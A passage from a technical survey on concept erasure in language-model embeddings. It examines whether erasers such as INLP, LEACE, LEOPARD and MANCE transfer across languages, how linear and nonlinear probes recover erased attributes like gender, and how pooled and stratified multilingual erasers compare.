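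A raw cosine can be very misleading because real vectors don't have equal noise in all directions. Suppose B has two coordinates, with class means that differ by 3 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and within-class standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If d_A points along the first coordinate, the cosine between d_A and d_B is 0.995. But the second coordinate separates the classes just as well as the first, because its noise is also ten times smaller. After the eraser deletes the first coordinate, a new probe still scores 93%, compared with 98% before. The cosine predicts leakage when it is measured after rescaling the space so that B's within-class noise is equal in all directions, and here that cosine is only 0.71.

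### Gender in English, French and Spanish

The main direct evidence is the recovery test that Gonen and colleagues ran on mBERT, which has 110 million parameters and is small by current standards. For INLP, they used support vector machines as classifiers and chose 100 rounds because this was enough to remove gender within each language.

The table sets the results of that test beside those of their probe-transfer experiment, which involved no erasure.

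| Probe or eraser fitted on | Tested on | Transferred probe, no erasure | New probe after erasure | Always guessing the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 99.27% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| French | English | 98.10% | 97.6% | 53.7% |
| Spanish | English | 97.29% | 98.1% | 53.7% |
| English | French | 95.97% | 95.1% | 71.5% |
| French | French | 97.50% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| Spanish | French | 94.61% | 94.9% | 71.5% |
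| English | Spanish | 84.04% | 82.8% | 72.6% |
| French | Spanish | 84.10% | 82.6% | 72.6% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 85.97% | 72.5% | 72.6% |

Probes tested in another language scored only 1.2 to 2.9 points lower than a probe trained in that language, but erasers didn't transfer. Leakage across languages ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, as the previous section showed. With the Spanish eraser, new probes in English and French did slightly better than the Spanish probe had done on those languages, so the information the eraser left behind was at least as useful to a probe as the information the languages shared.

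Gonen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained probes to predict each person's profession. The in-language eraser lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 78.1% in English, 73.0% to 68.2% in French and 57.8% to 51.8% in Spanish, probably because gender and profession are correlated. An eraser from another language never lowered it by more than 0.7 points. So the cross-language erasers hardly changed the information that mattered for predicting either gender or profession.

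The INLP result also has implications for LEACE and SAL. INLP brought English gender accuracy down to the majority rate, which suggests that it removed the English class-mean difference almost completely, along with many other directions. LEACE or mean projection fitted on the same English data would remove only that difference. Any linear predictor that survives INLP would therefore survive these erasers too, and French gender should be decodable with at least about the 95.1% accuracy in the table. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, but the argument depends only on the INLP result and the algebra above.

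Real leakage was also larger than the worked example predicts. Under the example's assumptions and French's actual gender balance, a new probe could score at most about 84% after erasure, given that the English probe scored 96.0% on French and the French probe scored 97.5%. The new probe scored 95.1%. The noise in French probably differs from the noise in English, or isn't normally distributed, so the class-mean differences are less alike in the relevant sense than the good transfer suggests.

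### Shared and language-specific directions

To explain the two results, Gonen and colleagues asked how much the gender subspaces of two languages overlap. The gender subspace of a language is the space spanned by the 100 directions that INLP removed. Their test for English and French goes as follows:

1. Project the English vectors onto the English gender subspace, which keeps only the components along those 100 directions.
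2. Project the French gender directions out of the result.
3. Measure how much variance is left, adding it up over the principal components.

Less variance remained after step 2 than after step 1, but still well above zero. The two subspaces therefore overlap only partly, since step 2 would have removed all the remaining variance if they were the same and none if they were orthogonal. The pairs involving Spanish showed the same pattern.

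Removing any set of directions can lower the variance, so they included random controls. In the first, they replaced the French projection in step 2 with a random one of the same size. This left more variance than the French projection did, so the English and French subspaces overlap more than they would by chance. In the second, they replaced the English gender subspace in step 1 with a random subspace of the same size. This kept much less variance, which they attribute to gender being prominent in biographies. As a sanity check, they also removed the English directions in step 2, which necessarily left no variance.

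This test measures variance, not decodability, and not all the variance along a gender direction is due to gender. Some may come from differences in profession or writing style. The test shows that the subspaces partly coincide, but not how much of the overlap encodes gender.

The second analysis compared individual directions. INLP produces its classifiers in order, with the most accurate first. Gonen and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each of the first 100 English classifiers and each of the first 100 French ones. The three most similar pairs were the first English and French classifiers (0.777), the second (0.597) and the third (0.453). The average absolute similarity over all pairs was 0.037, close to the 0.029 expected between random directions in mBERT's 768 dimensions.

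The accuracy of the individual classifiers is consistent with this. The first two or three classifiers in each language predicted gender about as well in the other languages as in their own. Later classifiers remained useful in their own language but did much worse in the others.

These cosines also give a rough idea of what an eraser fitted on another language misses. The English directions are orthogonal to each other, so the English eraser removes at least 0.777² ≈ 60% of the squared length of the first French classifier, and at least 36% and 21% for the second and third. The true shares are somewhat higher because the other English directions contribute a little. Most of the remaining French classifiers have near-zero similarity to any single English direction.

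A probe can transfer to another language even when an eraser does not. The probe needs only one good direction that both languages share, but erasure transfers only if they share every informative direction, because a new probe can use any that remain. Gonen and colleagues draw this conclusion from their results. A successful probe transfer is therefore weak evidence that an eraser will transfer.

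A binary attribute such as gender has just one class-mean difference, d_B, but many directions are informative about it, because any weight vector that isn't orthogonal to d_B gives at least some information. Canceling d_B makes all of them useless at once. The English eraser cancels only the part of the French difference that lies within its own 100 directions, so every weight vector that picks up the rest is still informative. The directions that Gonen and colleagues call language-specific correspond to that remaining part.

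### Limits of the mBERT experiment

English, French and Spanish are a narrow sample. All three are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, French and Spanish are closely related, and English has borrowed heavily from French. Gonen and colleagues also tried to include German but couldn't collect enough biographies. In one way, the narrow sample strengthens the finding, since transfer should be easiest between closely related languages. But the experiment can't show how leakage changes with linguistic distance or script.

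The experiments covered only vectors from the last layer, and the middle layers may share more between languages. All the probes were linear, which is the right test for a linear eraser, but other methods might recover more. The labels treat gender as binary and come from heuristics based on names and pronouns, so the probes are partly detecting the presence of certain words.

The change of corpus is a more serious problem. Without a second English corpus, the experiment can't show how much of the leakage comes from that change. The change is unlikely to account for all the leakage, because the biographies were collected from the same web archive by similar methods.

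### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment on a newer model by fitting an eraser for a demographic or grammatical attribute on one language and training a probe to recover the attribute on another. The closest studies erase something other than such an attribute or measure something other than decodability.

*Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* fits LEACE on 2,560 sentences from each of twelve languages to erase the language of a sentence in Llama3.1-8B, gemma3-4b and Qwen3-4B. It leaves out German, Turkish, Dutch, Ukrainian, Indonesian and Swahili. A linear classifier trained after erasure, on sentences from a different corpus, identified the twelve source languages with roughly 50% to 80% accuracy, clearly lower than before erasure. For the six left-out languages, accuracy stayed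 at almost 100%.

The parallel-means argument predicts this failure. Twelve languages have twelve means, and the differences between them span at most eleven dimensions. The eraser removes these differences, but the difference between, say, the German and Dutch means will generally point partly outside that space. This is a harder case than gender, though, because German is an entirely new class, while gender in French is another version of a distinction already in the eraser's English data. Erasure is also imperfect for the source languages, so part of the leakage has nothing to do with leaving languages out. The paper suggests that the change of corpus or overfitting by the classifier may be responsible.

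LEACE did remove some of the information in the left-out languages. In a plot of the component it removed, sentences in the six languages still form separate clusters by language. As in mBERT, the removed directions held part of the information, but enough lay outside them for a new probe to succeed.

Punglia and colleagues measured this kind of partial coverage, although all eleven of their languages were source languages. For pairs of translations of the same problem, they computed the share of the squared length of the difference between the two vectors that lay within the removed subspace. When only one direction is removed, this share is the squared cosine, so a cosine of 0.777 corresponds to 60%. In the middle layers where coverage was lowest, ten directions computed from the language averages covered only 24% to 45% on the new corpus, depending on the model. Differences measured on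 individual problems contain noise that a class average would remove, so the average differences were probably covered better.

Shao and colleagues found that erasers fitted on English had mixed effects on the gender gap in a profession classifier's true positive rate. In Llama-3.1-8B, SAL left the gap essentially unchanged in German (26.8 to 27.0 points) and French (25.0 to 25.1), but it also did little in English (13.7 to 13.0), so the result is weak evidence about transfer. In mBERT, SAL reduced the gap more in German (27.6 to 23.1) than in English (15.4 to 13.5). This gap can also change for reasons unrelated to whether gender is decodable.

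*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) also supports the first half of the asymmetry, that languages share at least one useful direction. Rahbar trained probes to tell correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement in 17 languages, using the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. He then added the direction from one language to the model's internal vectors while it read sentences in another, and measured how much more strongly the model preferred the correct sentence. Directions from other languages increased this preference more than random directions of the same size in 223 of 272 language pairs, by an average of 2.85 nats (units of log-probability). A language's own direction had a larger effect, averaging 6.21 nats. These results are consistent with partly shared directions, but Rahbar didn't test erasure.

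Some shared directions look much more alike across languages than the gender classifiers in mBERT do. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares sentiment directions from single languages with one computed from several languages together. In versions of Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2, the cosine similarities, averaged over layers, range from 0.937 for Javanese in Qwen-3 to above 0.99 for several languages in Llama-3.2.

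These numbers compare each language with a mixture, not with another language, so they don't show that an eraser would transfer. In Qwen-3, Chinese has a cosine of 0.985 with the mixture and Javanese 0.937. If these values held at a single layer, the cosine between Chinese and Javanese could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.98. In the worked example, a new probe would score 78% at a cosine of 0.86 and 61% at 0.98, where chance is 50%. Even with a very high cosine, the attribute can remain easy to decode if the leftover difference lies in directions with little noise.

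### Results that seem to point the other way

A few studies find that an intervention carries over to other languages. In one, by Brinkmann and colleagues, switching off shared features lowered the performance of grammatical probes in Llama-3-8B to 61%. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. This appears to erase the attribute in every language at once.

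However, they appear to have used frozen probes, trained before the intervention and reused afterwards. They also chose the features for their influence on those probes, so a large drop was to be expected. The experiment shows that the original probes relied mostly on shared features, which fits how well probes transfer in mBERT. It doesn't show what a new probe could recover from the language-specific features that remained.

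*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* tests methods for making a model forget particular knowledge, and most of them fail to remove it beyond the language they were applied in. Projecting out a subspace that the languages share does make the model forget in held-out languages, while removing a language-specific remainder limits forgetting to that language. The paper measures what the model can still do with the knowledge, not whether a probe can find it. A model may depend on the shared part to answer questions, so removing that part could change its answers even if other traces of the knowledge remained.

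*Dual Debiasing* (2025) examines whether languages share their encoding of gender bias by editing a model with prompts in one or more languages and testing it in another. On one measure of bias, German prompts gave the largest reduction in both Czech and German, but for representational bias the paper recommends prompts in the language being tested. An edit made with prompts in one language can therefore change a model's biased behavior in another, but these results don't show whether a new probe could still decode gender there.

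## Linear and nonlinear recovery probes

The recovery tests described so far used linear probes, which, when fitted with a convex loss, detect only differences between class means. A nonlinear probe can also detect differences in spread or shape between classes that have the same mean. An attribute can therefore survive in a left-out language because the eraser left the class means unequal, because the classes differ in other ways, or both.

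### What each probe can detect

Suppose that after erasure each vector has two coordinates, and that two equally common classes both follow a normal distribution around (0, 0). The standard deviation in every direction is 1 for class A and 3 for class B, so A is more concentrated near the centre. The class means are equal, so logistic regression fits a constant. A rule based on distance from the centre does much better. The two densities are equal on a circle of radius 2.2, where r² = (9/4) ln 9 ≈ 4.94. Guessing A inside the circle and B outside is right for 92% of A and 76% of B, or 84% overall. The best straight line gets 62%, but logistic regression does not fit that line.

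A linear probe could find the circle if it also had the squares of the coordinates. The average of x₁² is 1 in class A and 9 in class B, so the class means differ in the enlarged vectors. Kernel methods generalise this idea with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors and equals a dot product in some larger feature space. A support vector machine (SVM) can use a kernel to fit a linear boundary in that space without computing the extra coordinates. A degree-2 polynomial kernel supplies squares and products, so the SVM can detect differences in variance and correlation. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), has an infinite-dimensional feature space in which two class means coincide only if the two distributions are identical. A larger γ lets the boundary follow finer detail, but the SVM then needs more training data. A small neural network learns its own features instead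 of using a fixed kernel.

The guardedness result also holds for kernel probes. With unlimited data, a kernel probe fails exactly when the class means are equal in its feature space, but means that are equal in one feature space can differ in another. For example, suppose class A lies on a circle of radius 1.41 and class B is normal with standard deviation 1. Both classes have mean 0, variance 1 in each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates, so a degree-2 probe can't tell them apart. A Gaussian-kernel probe can learn where the circle is and, with enough data, separate the classes almost perfectly.

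### Nonlinear recovery within one language

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether an eraser built for one kernel also protects against probes that use other kernels. They took GloVe vectors of male-biased and female-biased words, removed one direction in the feature space of a chosen kernel, and trained a network to make the corresponding change to the original vectors. Before erasure, probes with each kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. The table shows how well new probes predicted it after erasure.

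| Kernel the eraser targeted | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Probe with the same kernel, other settings | Probe with a sigmoid kernel | Neural network, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 49% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 49% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 49% | 97% |

Each eraser offered some protection against the probe it targeted but almost none against the same kernel with different settings. The neural network scored 97% after all seven erasers, including two that combined several kernels. Ravfogel and colleagues had hypothesised that one well-chosen kernel would capture gender completely, but they rejected the idea because of these results.

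The sigmoid probe was nearly perfect before erasure and at chance after it, while a neural network trained on the same erased vectors was right 97% of the time. A probe that works on the original vectors can therefore still miss information that an eraser leaves behind.

Later erasers try to match the whole distributions of the classes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection whose rank the user chooses. Training minimises the distance between the class means in the feature space of a mixture of Gaussian kernels, which is zero only if the projected distributions coincide. In practice, this objective did not reliably remove strong linear signals, so a two-stage version first applies a form of LEACE whose projection is orthogonal. At the same rank, this version usually made the attribute harder to recover than the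 one-stage version did.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on English biographies, using 768-dimensional BERT vectors. Before erasure, neural probes predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy, against a chance level of 53.5%. When the two-stage version kept 150 dimensions, gender accuracy fell to 55.9%, and accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered both accuracies to 54.1%. LEACE removes a single dimension to equalise two class means, whereas hiding gender from a neural network here required removing more than 600 dimensions, along with a good deal of other information.

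Obliviator is not restricted to projections. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a neural network to transform the vectors so that a kernel-based measure of their statistical dependence on the attribute shrinks while other information is preserved. They repeat this over many rounds, solving a second kernel problem after each to make the useful information easier to preserve. On biographies encoded by BERT, GPT-2, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model, they report reducing the accuracy of gender prediction almost to that of always guessing the majority gender. Erasure clearly reduced profession accuracy on BERT vectors, but only mildly on DeepSeek vectors when the eraser also had profession labels. This suggests that the loss depends partly on how a model arranges its information, as well as on the real correlation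 between gender and profession.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) report the widest measurement of what survives linear erasure. They erased three binary attributes from middle-layer vectors of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters: the gender of a biography's subject, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a safety label on model responses. Each combination of model and attribute had 7,200 training, 2,400 validation and 2,400 test examples. After each stage of erasure, they trained a new neural network with a hidden size of 128 to predict the attribute. The table gives its average accuracy over the 13 models.

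| Attribute | Majority guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and removal of two spread directions | After the full MANCE procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

The fourth column shows how much of the leakage came from differences in spread. After LEACE, Avitan and colleagues also projected out the two directions along which the covariance matrices of the two classes differed most. In Mistral-7B, this lowered probe accuracy for sycophancy from 92.0% to the majority rate of 55.1%, so the classes resembled the two nested clouds, with equal means and different widths. Accuracy for gender in the same model fell only from 85.1% to 81.5%. The remaining difference between the gender classes must lie in the spread along many other directions or in the shape of the distributions.

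INLP, which removes many directions, sometimes erases this kind of information by accident. For sycophancy in Mistral-7B, the neural probe's accuracy was 0.3 points above the majority rate after INLP and 37 points above it after LEACE. For gender in the same model, the two methods gave similar results, at 29.5 and 31.2 points above the majority rate.

The full procedure, MANCE++, then runs 60 rounds of small edits. It uses a neural probe to find a change to each vector that would alter its predicted attribute. It keeps only the part of that change along directions in which nearby unedited vectors vary, and moves the vector by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours. It retrains the probe every eight rounds. Avitan and colleagues allowed accuracy on a related task, such as predicting profession, to drop by at most 5 points. In 34 of the 38 settings that met this limit,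 the probe ended within half a point of chance, whereas after LEACE it averaged 18.6 points above chance.

### Reading the scores in a left-out language

All four studies erased attributes from English text, and none tested an eraser on a language it wasn't fitted on. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of nonlinear recovery in a language left out of the fitting. We can still work out in advance what such a measurement would mean.

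We can add a third coordinate to the earlier example of two nested clouds, independent of the others and with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The classes have the same mean on this coordinate in the source language, but their means are 2 apart in the left-out language, because part of the class-mean difference lies outside the direction that the eraser removed. With plenty of data, the probes would score as follows.

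| | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Source language** | 50%: linear erasure worked | 84%: a limit of linear erasure |
| **Left-out language** | 84%: the eraser did not transfer | 92%: both problems at once |

The two scores of 84% have different causes and need different fixes. A nonlinear probe that succeeds in the source language shows that the classes differ in more than their means. More data from any language won't help, because the eraser has already removed the difference in means. Removing the rest would take an eraser that targets differences in spread and shape. A linear probe that succeeds in the left-out language shows that the eraser missed part of that language's class-mean difference, and a linear eraser fitted on labelled data from that language would remove it.

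The nonlinear probe's 92% can't be interpreted alone, because the probe uses differences in spread as well as differences in means. The in-language eraser from the reference conditions separates the two. When LEACE is fitted on the left-out language itself, the nonlinear probe scores 84% in this example, so failed transfer adds 8 points to its accuracy. Failed transfer adds 34 points to the accuracy of the linear probe, which can use only differences in means. Subtracting a linear score from a nonlinear one doesn't measure the nonlinear share of the information.

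If a linear probe still scores above chance in the source language after erasure, that suggests a more basic problem than poor transfer between languages, such as too little fitting data or a change of corpus. That problem needs to be fixed before scores on the left-out languages can be much evidence about transfer.

It makes sense to run the linear probe in the left-out language first. In French, it was still right 95.1% of the time after the English eraser was applied, which already shows that the eraser failed, and a nonlinear probe could add at most 5 points. Nonlinear probes matter most when the linear probe is near chance and the eraser appears to have transferred. Then a linear test alone would support a claim that the attribute is gone, even if only the difference in means is gone.

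Nonlinear erasers also face the transfer problem. For LEOPARD to work in French, its projection would have to make the class distributions coincide in French as well as in English. It would therefore have to remove the entire French class-mean difference and also match the rest of the distributions. To edit a new vector, MANCE finds its neighbours in a stored set of unedited vectors. If that set contains only English, a French vector's neighbours reflect how English texts vary. Unlabelled French text could be added to the set, since the search doesn't use labels, but the probe that guides the edits would still have learned the attribute from English.

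### Why one failed neural probe proves little

A probe that beats chance on properly separated test data shows that the attribute is recoverable, but a probe at chance shows only that one classifier, trained in one way on a certain amount of data, didn't recover it. This limitation is modest for linear probes, because a convex loss has no poor local optima where training can get stuck, a guarantee that neural networks lack.

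Akbari and colleagues tested a simplified version of Obliviator that applied a single deep network and no further rounds. Their neural probes scored at chance on its output, but an SVM with a Gaussian kernel predicted gender from the same vectors with about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the number of dimensions with Obliviator's kernel step and retrained the neural probes, the probes were about as accurate as the SVM. Gender had therefore been recoverable from the original vectors, but the neural probes had been too hard to train on them.

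A similar failure probably occurred in the experiments of Avitan and colleagues. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, their neural probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the majority rate, but 60.6% after they also removed the two spread directions. Removing directions can't add information. A network trained on the LEACE vectors could learn the extra projection in its first layer and reach the same 60.6%, so the lower score most likely reflects a probe that failed to train. The gap is also too large to be sampling error, since the standard error of an accuracy on 2,400 examples is about 1 point. Without the second measurement, linear erasure would have appeared to hide gender from neural networks as well in Gemma-3-12B.

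Akbari and colleagues use two kinds of probe. They train a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units from three random starts, and a Gaussian-kernel SVM with seven combinations of γ and C, the penalty for misclassified training points. The leakage score is the highest accuracy among the ten runs. This is the right rule because one successful probe is enough to show that the attribute is recoverable. They also tried a five-layer network and random forests, but the original probes were a more demanding test.

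Different probes may explain why evaluations of the same erasers differ. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, on the biographies with standard neural probes and found gender accuracy 5 and 3 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues used their battery of probes on frozen BERT vectors of the same dataset and found gender accuracy 8 points above chance for the best competing eraser, in a comparison that included FaRM and KRaM. The two teams trained the erasers separately, so the probes may not account for the whole difference.

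Taking the maximum inflates the score, especially with a small test set. Ten independent probes that guess at random on 180 test tweets would average 50%, but the best of the ten would average about 56%. With 2,400 test examples it would average 51.6%. Real probes make overlapping errors, so the bias would be smaller, but in a language with few labels it could still look like leakage. One remedy is to choose the best probe on validation data and score only that one on the test data. Another is to run all the probes on shuffled labels and use their maximum score as the chance level.

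The evaluation of MANCE has the opposite bias. For each setting, Avitan and colleagues report the round whose test score is closest to chance, among the rounds that did little enough damage. A trajectory has 60 rounds, so a single probe that fails to train could make a setting look fully erased. The probe that measures leakage is also weaker than the probe that guides the edits. It has a hidden size of 128 and trains for 200 steps, while the guiding probe has a hidden size of 512 and trains for 800. The final probes also appear to learn from the same 7,200 examples that the eraser was fitted on, which can hide leakage that a probe with fresh data would find. These weaknesses don't show that gender remains recoverable after MANCE, but the scores near chance would be more convincing with a battery of probes like Obliviator's. Avitan and colleagues describe their leakage figures as measurements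 under a fixed probe protocol, not guarantees.

A probe's capacity is the range of patterns it can fit. A probe with too little capacity can't represent the boundary, as with the straight line and the two clouds, and one with too much can memorise its training examples and then score at chance on new ones. Comparing training and test accuracy helps to tell these cases apart. High training accuracy with chance-level test accuracy suggests memorising, and low accuracy on both suggests that the classes overlap or that training failed. Akbari and colleagues use low training accuracy as evidence of erasure, since late in the process even their five-layer network could hardly fit its training data. A network that fails to train would give the same result, so it helps to run the check with an SVM as well, whose training is a convex problem. Akbari and colleagues also warn that in a high-dimensional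 space a flexible enough probe can fit any finite sample, which makes training accuracy useless if the capacity is too high.

### Probing with few labels

Small training sets make all of this harder in a low-resource language. The Portuguese tweets in Shao and colleagues' experiments provided about 800 training examples, a ninth of what Avitan and colleagues gave their probes. With 4,096-dimensional vectors, a network with 128 hidden units has over 500,000 weights in its first layer alone. It may well miss a difference in spread that it would find with ten times the data, so a score at chance could result from the small sample rather than from successful erasure.

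You can check this in the source language, where labels are plentiful, by training the same battery on 800 examples and seeing whether it still detects the nonlinear information it found with the full set. If accuracy in English drops from 84% to 55% with the smaller training set, a score of 55% in Portuguese isn't evidence that erasure worked any better in Portuguese. You can also plant a signal in the erased Portuguese vectors by tripling the spread of one class along two directions, then test whether the battery detects it.

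Two further steps can make better use of scarce labels. The first is to reduce the number of dimensions before training, for example by keeping the directions of highest variance. These directions can be computed from unlabelled text, which is usually easier to find. Akbari and colleagues observed that reducing dimensions often made their probes more accurate, but it may also discard the attribute, so the battery should include runs on the full vectors. The second step is to train a nonlinear probe on erased English vectors and apply it to the erased Portuguese ones. If it beats chance, the attribute is recoverable in Portuguese, but if it doesn't, the probe may have learned a pattern specific to English.

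The number of labels a probe needs also depends on the erased vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore report minimum description length as well as accuracy. It measures the effort a probe needs to predict the attribute, so higher values mean the attribute is harder to extract. On the biographies, FaRM left gender accuracy at 58.8% with a description length of 237 kilobits, while LEOPARD with 50 dimensions left it at 54.1% with 194 kilobits. FaRM looks worse than LEOPARD by accuracy but better by description length. A probe trained on 800 labels may fail to recover an attribute that a probe trained on 80,000 could recover, so a recovery score from a low-resource language should always come with the size of the probe's training set.

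## Fitting the eraser on one language or on several

An eraser fitted on English misses whatever part of the French class-mean difference points in a direction that English doesn't use. More source languages should help, because each may contribute a direction that English lacks. There are four main ways to fit the eraser:

1. A single-source eraser uses labelled vectors from one language, as in the mBERT experiment of Gonen and colleagues.
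2. A pooled eraser treats the vectors of all the source languages as one dataset and ignores which language each came from.
3. A sequential eraser is a chain. You fit an eraser on the first language, apply it to the data of every language, fit a second eraser on the second language's erased vectors, and so on.
4. A stratified eraser makes the class means equal inside every source language in a single step.

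In a sequential eraser, each projection has to be fitted on the output of the previous one. Suppose the class-mean differences of languages A and B are (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41). Mean projection fitted on A leaves B with a difference of (0, 1.41), and a second projection fitted on B's vectors after the first erasure removes it completely. If you fit both projections on the original vectors instead, the second one removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves B with a difference of length 1, half its original length.

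Ordinary LEACE can fit a stratified eraser if the labels have one column per source language. In the French column, each French text gets its class label (0 or 1) minus the share of class 1 among French texts, and every other text gets 0. The covariance between the vectors and this column is proportional to the French class-mean difference, so running LEACE on all the columns together removes the class-mean difference in every source language. You need to know a text's language only while fitting. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* derives an eraser this way and calls it TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), although its groups are task labels on images, not languages.

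For a binary attribute, sequential and stratified erasers remove the same subspace, the span of the source languages' class-mean differences. An unregularised linear recovery probe therefore scores the same after either one, but the stratified eraser moves the vectors less on average. Both can remove one dimension per source language, while LEACE fitted on one language or on pooled data removes only one in total.

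### Leave-one-language-out evaluation

The standard way to compare these designs is to fit the eraser on all the languages but one, run the recovery test on the one left out, and repeat until every language has been left out once. The source languages need the same test, because some designs fail to erase the attribute even there.

The total number of fitting examples should be the same whether the eraser is fitted on one language or several, for example 10,000 English texts or 2,000 texts from each of five languages. Otherwise, an improvement may come from more data rather than more languages. Settings such as the number of removed dimensions have to be chosen using only the source languages, because choosing them by the left-out language's score effectively makes it a source language. Picking the best single source language by its score on the left-out language has the same problem.

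The folds also overlap. With six languages, any two folds share four of their five source languages, so the six leakage scores carry less information than scores from six independent experiments. An average over the folds can hide a language where the eraser fails completely, so it makes sense to report each language's score separately.

### What pooling removes

Suppose class 1 is equally common in every source language. Each language then makes up the same fraction of both classes in the pool, and the pooled class-mean difference is a weighted average:

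d_pool = Σ s_ℓ d_ℓ

Here d_ℓ is the class-mean difference of language ℓ and s_ℓ is that language's share of the pooled data. LEACE and mean projection remove this one direction.

If two languages have equal amounts of data and differences of (2, 0) and (0, 2), the pooled difference is (1, 1). Projecting it out turns (2, 0) into (1, −1) and (0, 2) into (−1, 1), so a difference of length 1.41 remains in each language. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a new probe's accuracy in either language falls only from 84% to 76%, so the leakage is 0.76.

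The pooled eraser has therefore failed in both languages it was fitted on, even though linear guardedness holds exactly for the pool. The two leftover differences point in opposite directions and average to zero, so a linear probe trained on both languages together can't recover the attribute. The problem shows up only if you train a separate probe for each language. If the languages have the same overall mean, a probe trained on the first language's erased vectors is only 24% accurate on the second, because the remaining signal has the opposite sign there.

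If the differences are instead (2, 0) and (−2, 0), they average to zero, so the eraser removes nothing and both languages keep their full difference. This can happen by accident if one dataset codes women as 1 and the other codes men as 1. The differences cancel exactly only when both languages supply the same amount of data. If the first supplies twice as much, the pooled difference is (0.67, 0), and removing that direction erases the attribute completely in both languages. When the amounts are nearly equal, the pooled difference is so short that sampling noise largely determines its direction.

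The weights s_ℓ also matter when nothing cancels. English texts would make up 86% of a pool of Gonen and colleagues' English and French biographies. If the differences were (2, 0) in English and (0, 2) in French, a pooled eraser would leave a difference of 0.33 in English and 1.97 in French, so it would in effect be an English eraser. Equal weights avoid this imbalance but do not solve the first problem, where they left a difference of 1.41 in both languages.

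### When the attribute is more common in some languages

The weighted average is only part of the pooled difference when class balance varies between languages. In the biographies used by Gonen and colleagues, about 46% of the English texts are about women, compared with 29% of the French and 27% of the Spanish. If you pool equal numbers from each language, 45% of the women in the pool have English biographies but only 27% of the men do. The average vector for women is therefore closer to the English average than the one for men is, and the pooled difference includes some of the difference between languages.

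In general, let p_ℓ be the share of class 1 in language ℓ and m_ℓ the mean of that language's vectors, and let p and m be the same quantities for the whole pool. Then

d_pool = [Σ s_ℓ p_ℓ(1 − p_ℓ) d_ℓ + Σ s_ℓ (p_ℓ − p)(m_ℓ − m)] / (p(1 − p)).

The first sum is a weighted combination of the within-language differences, and the second contains only language identity. For the biography shares, the first sum is about 0.97 times an average gender difference, and the second is 0.18 times the distance between the English mean and a mixture of the French and Spanish means.

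Even a factor of 0.18 can matter, because languages can be far apart. Suppose the gender difference is (2, 0) in all three languages, which is the best possible case for transfer, and the English mean is 10 units from the other two along the second coordinate. The pooled difference is then about (1.94, 1.78). Removing that direction leaves a gender difference of 1.36 in every language, so leakage is 0.74 with the same noise as before. An eraser fitted on any one of the three languages would have removed the gender difference completely in all of them.

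The simplest fix is to subtract each language's own mean from its vectors before computing the pooled difference, which makes the second sum zero. Sampling the same class balance in every language has the same effect but discards data.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves a more general version of this conflict for a binary attribute and two groups. If the attribute is more common in one group, an eraser that achieves guardedness over the pooled data can achieve it within both groups only if it also makes the group means equal. This follows from the formula above, because guardedness over the pooled data means that the two sums add up to zero after erasure. If the group means still differ, the second sum isn't zero, so the first can't be either, and a class-mean difference must remain in at least one group.

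The groups in the paper are task labels, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Applying the result to languages is an inference, but the algebra doesn't depend on what defines the groups. With three or more languages, the terms of the second sum could also cancel each other, but this would require a coincidence among the language means.

In the X-ray experiments, the attribute was a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. In one analysis, the eraser was fitted on the same embeddings that the attacker later received, so LEACE's guarantee held exactly. Even so, a logistic regression given the diagnosis could detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. After TC-LEACE, the figures were 0.502 and 0.483, so equalising the means within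 each group removed the signal that LEACE had left.

On new patients, the advantage disappeared, probably because the group without a collapsed lung had only about 100 images with a tube from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. The same kind of attacker reached an average AUROC within the diagnosis groups of 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.822 before erasure. TC-LEACE still preserved more of the diagnosis signal. The AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE, which had removed part of that signal along with the tube, but only to 0.865 after TC-LEACE. A pooled eraser in a multilingual model would remove some language identity in the same way.

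A drawback of a stratified eraser is that the attribute remains predictable from language. In the pooled biographies, knowing only a text's language would give an AUROC of about 0.59 for gender, because English texts are more likely to be about women. A probe trained on all three languages could use this difference even if it could not recover gender within any one of them. Whether that counts as leakage depends on the purpose. If the aim is to hide an applicant's gender from someone who can already see that the application is in English, the relevant test is whether gender can be recovered within each language.

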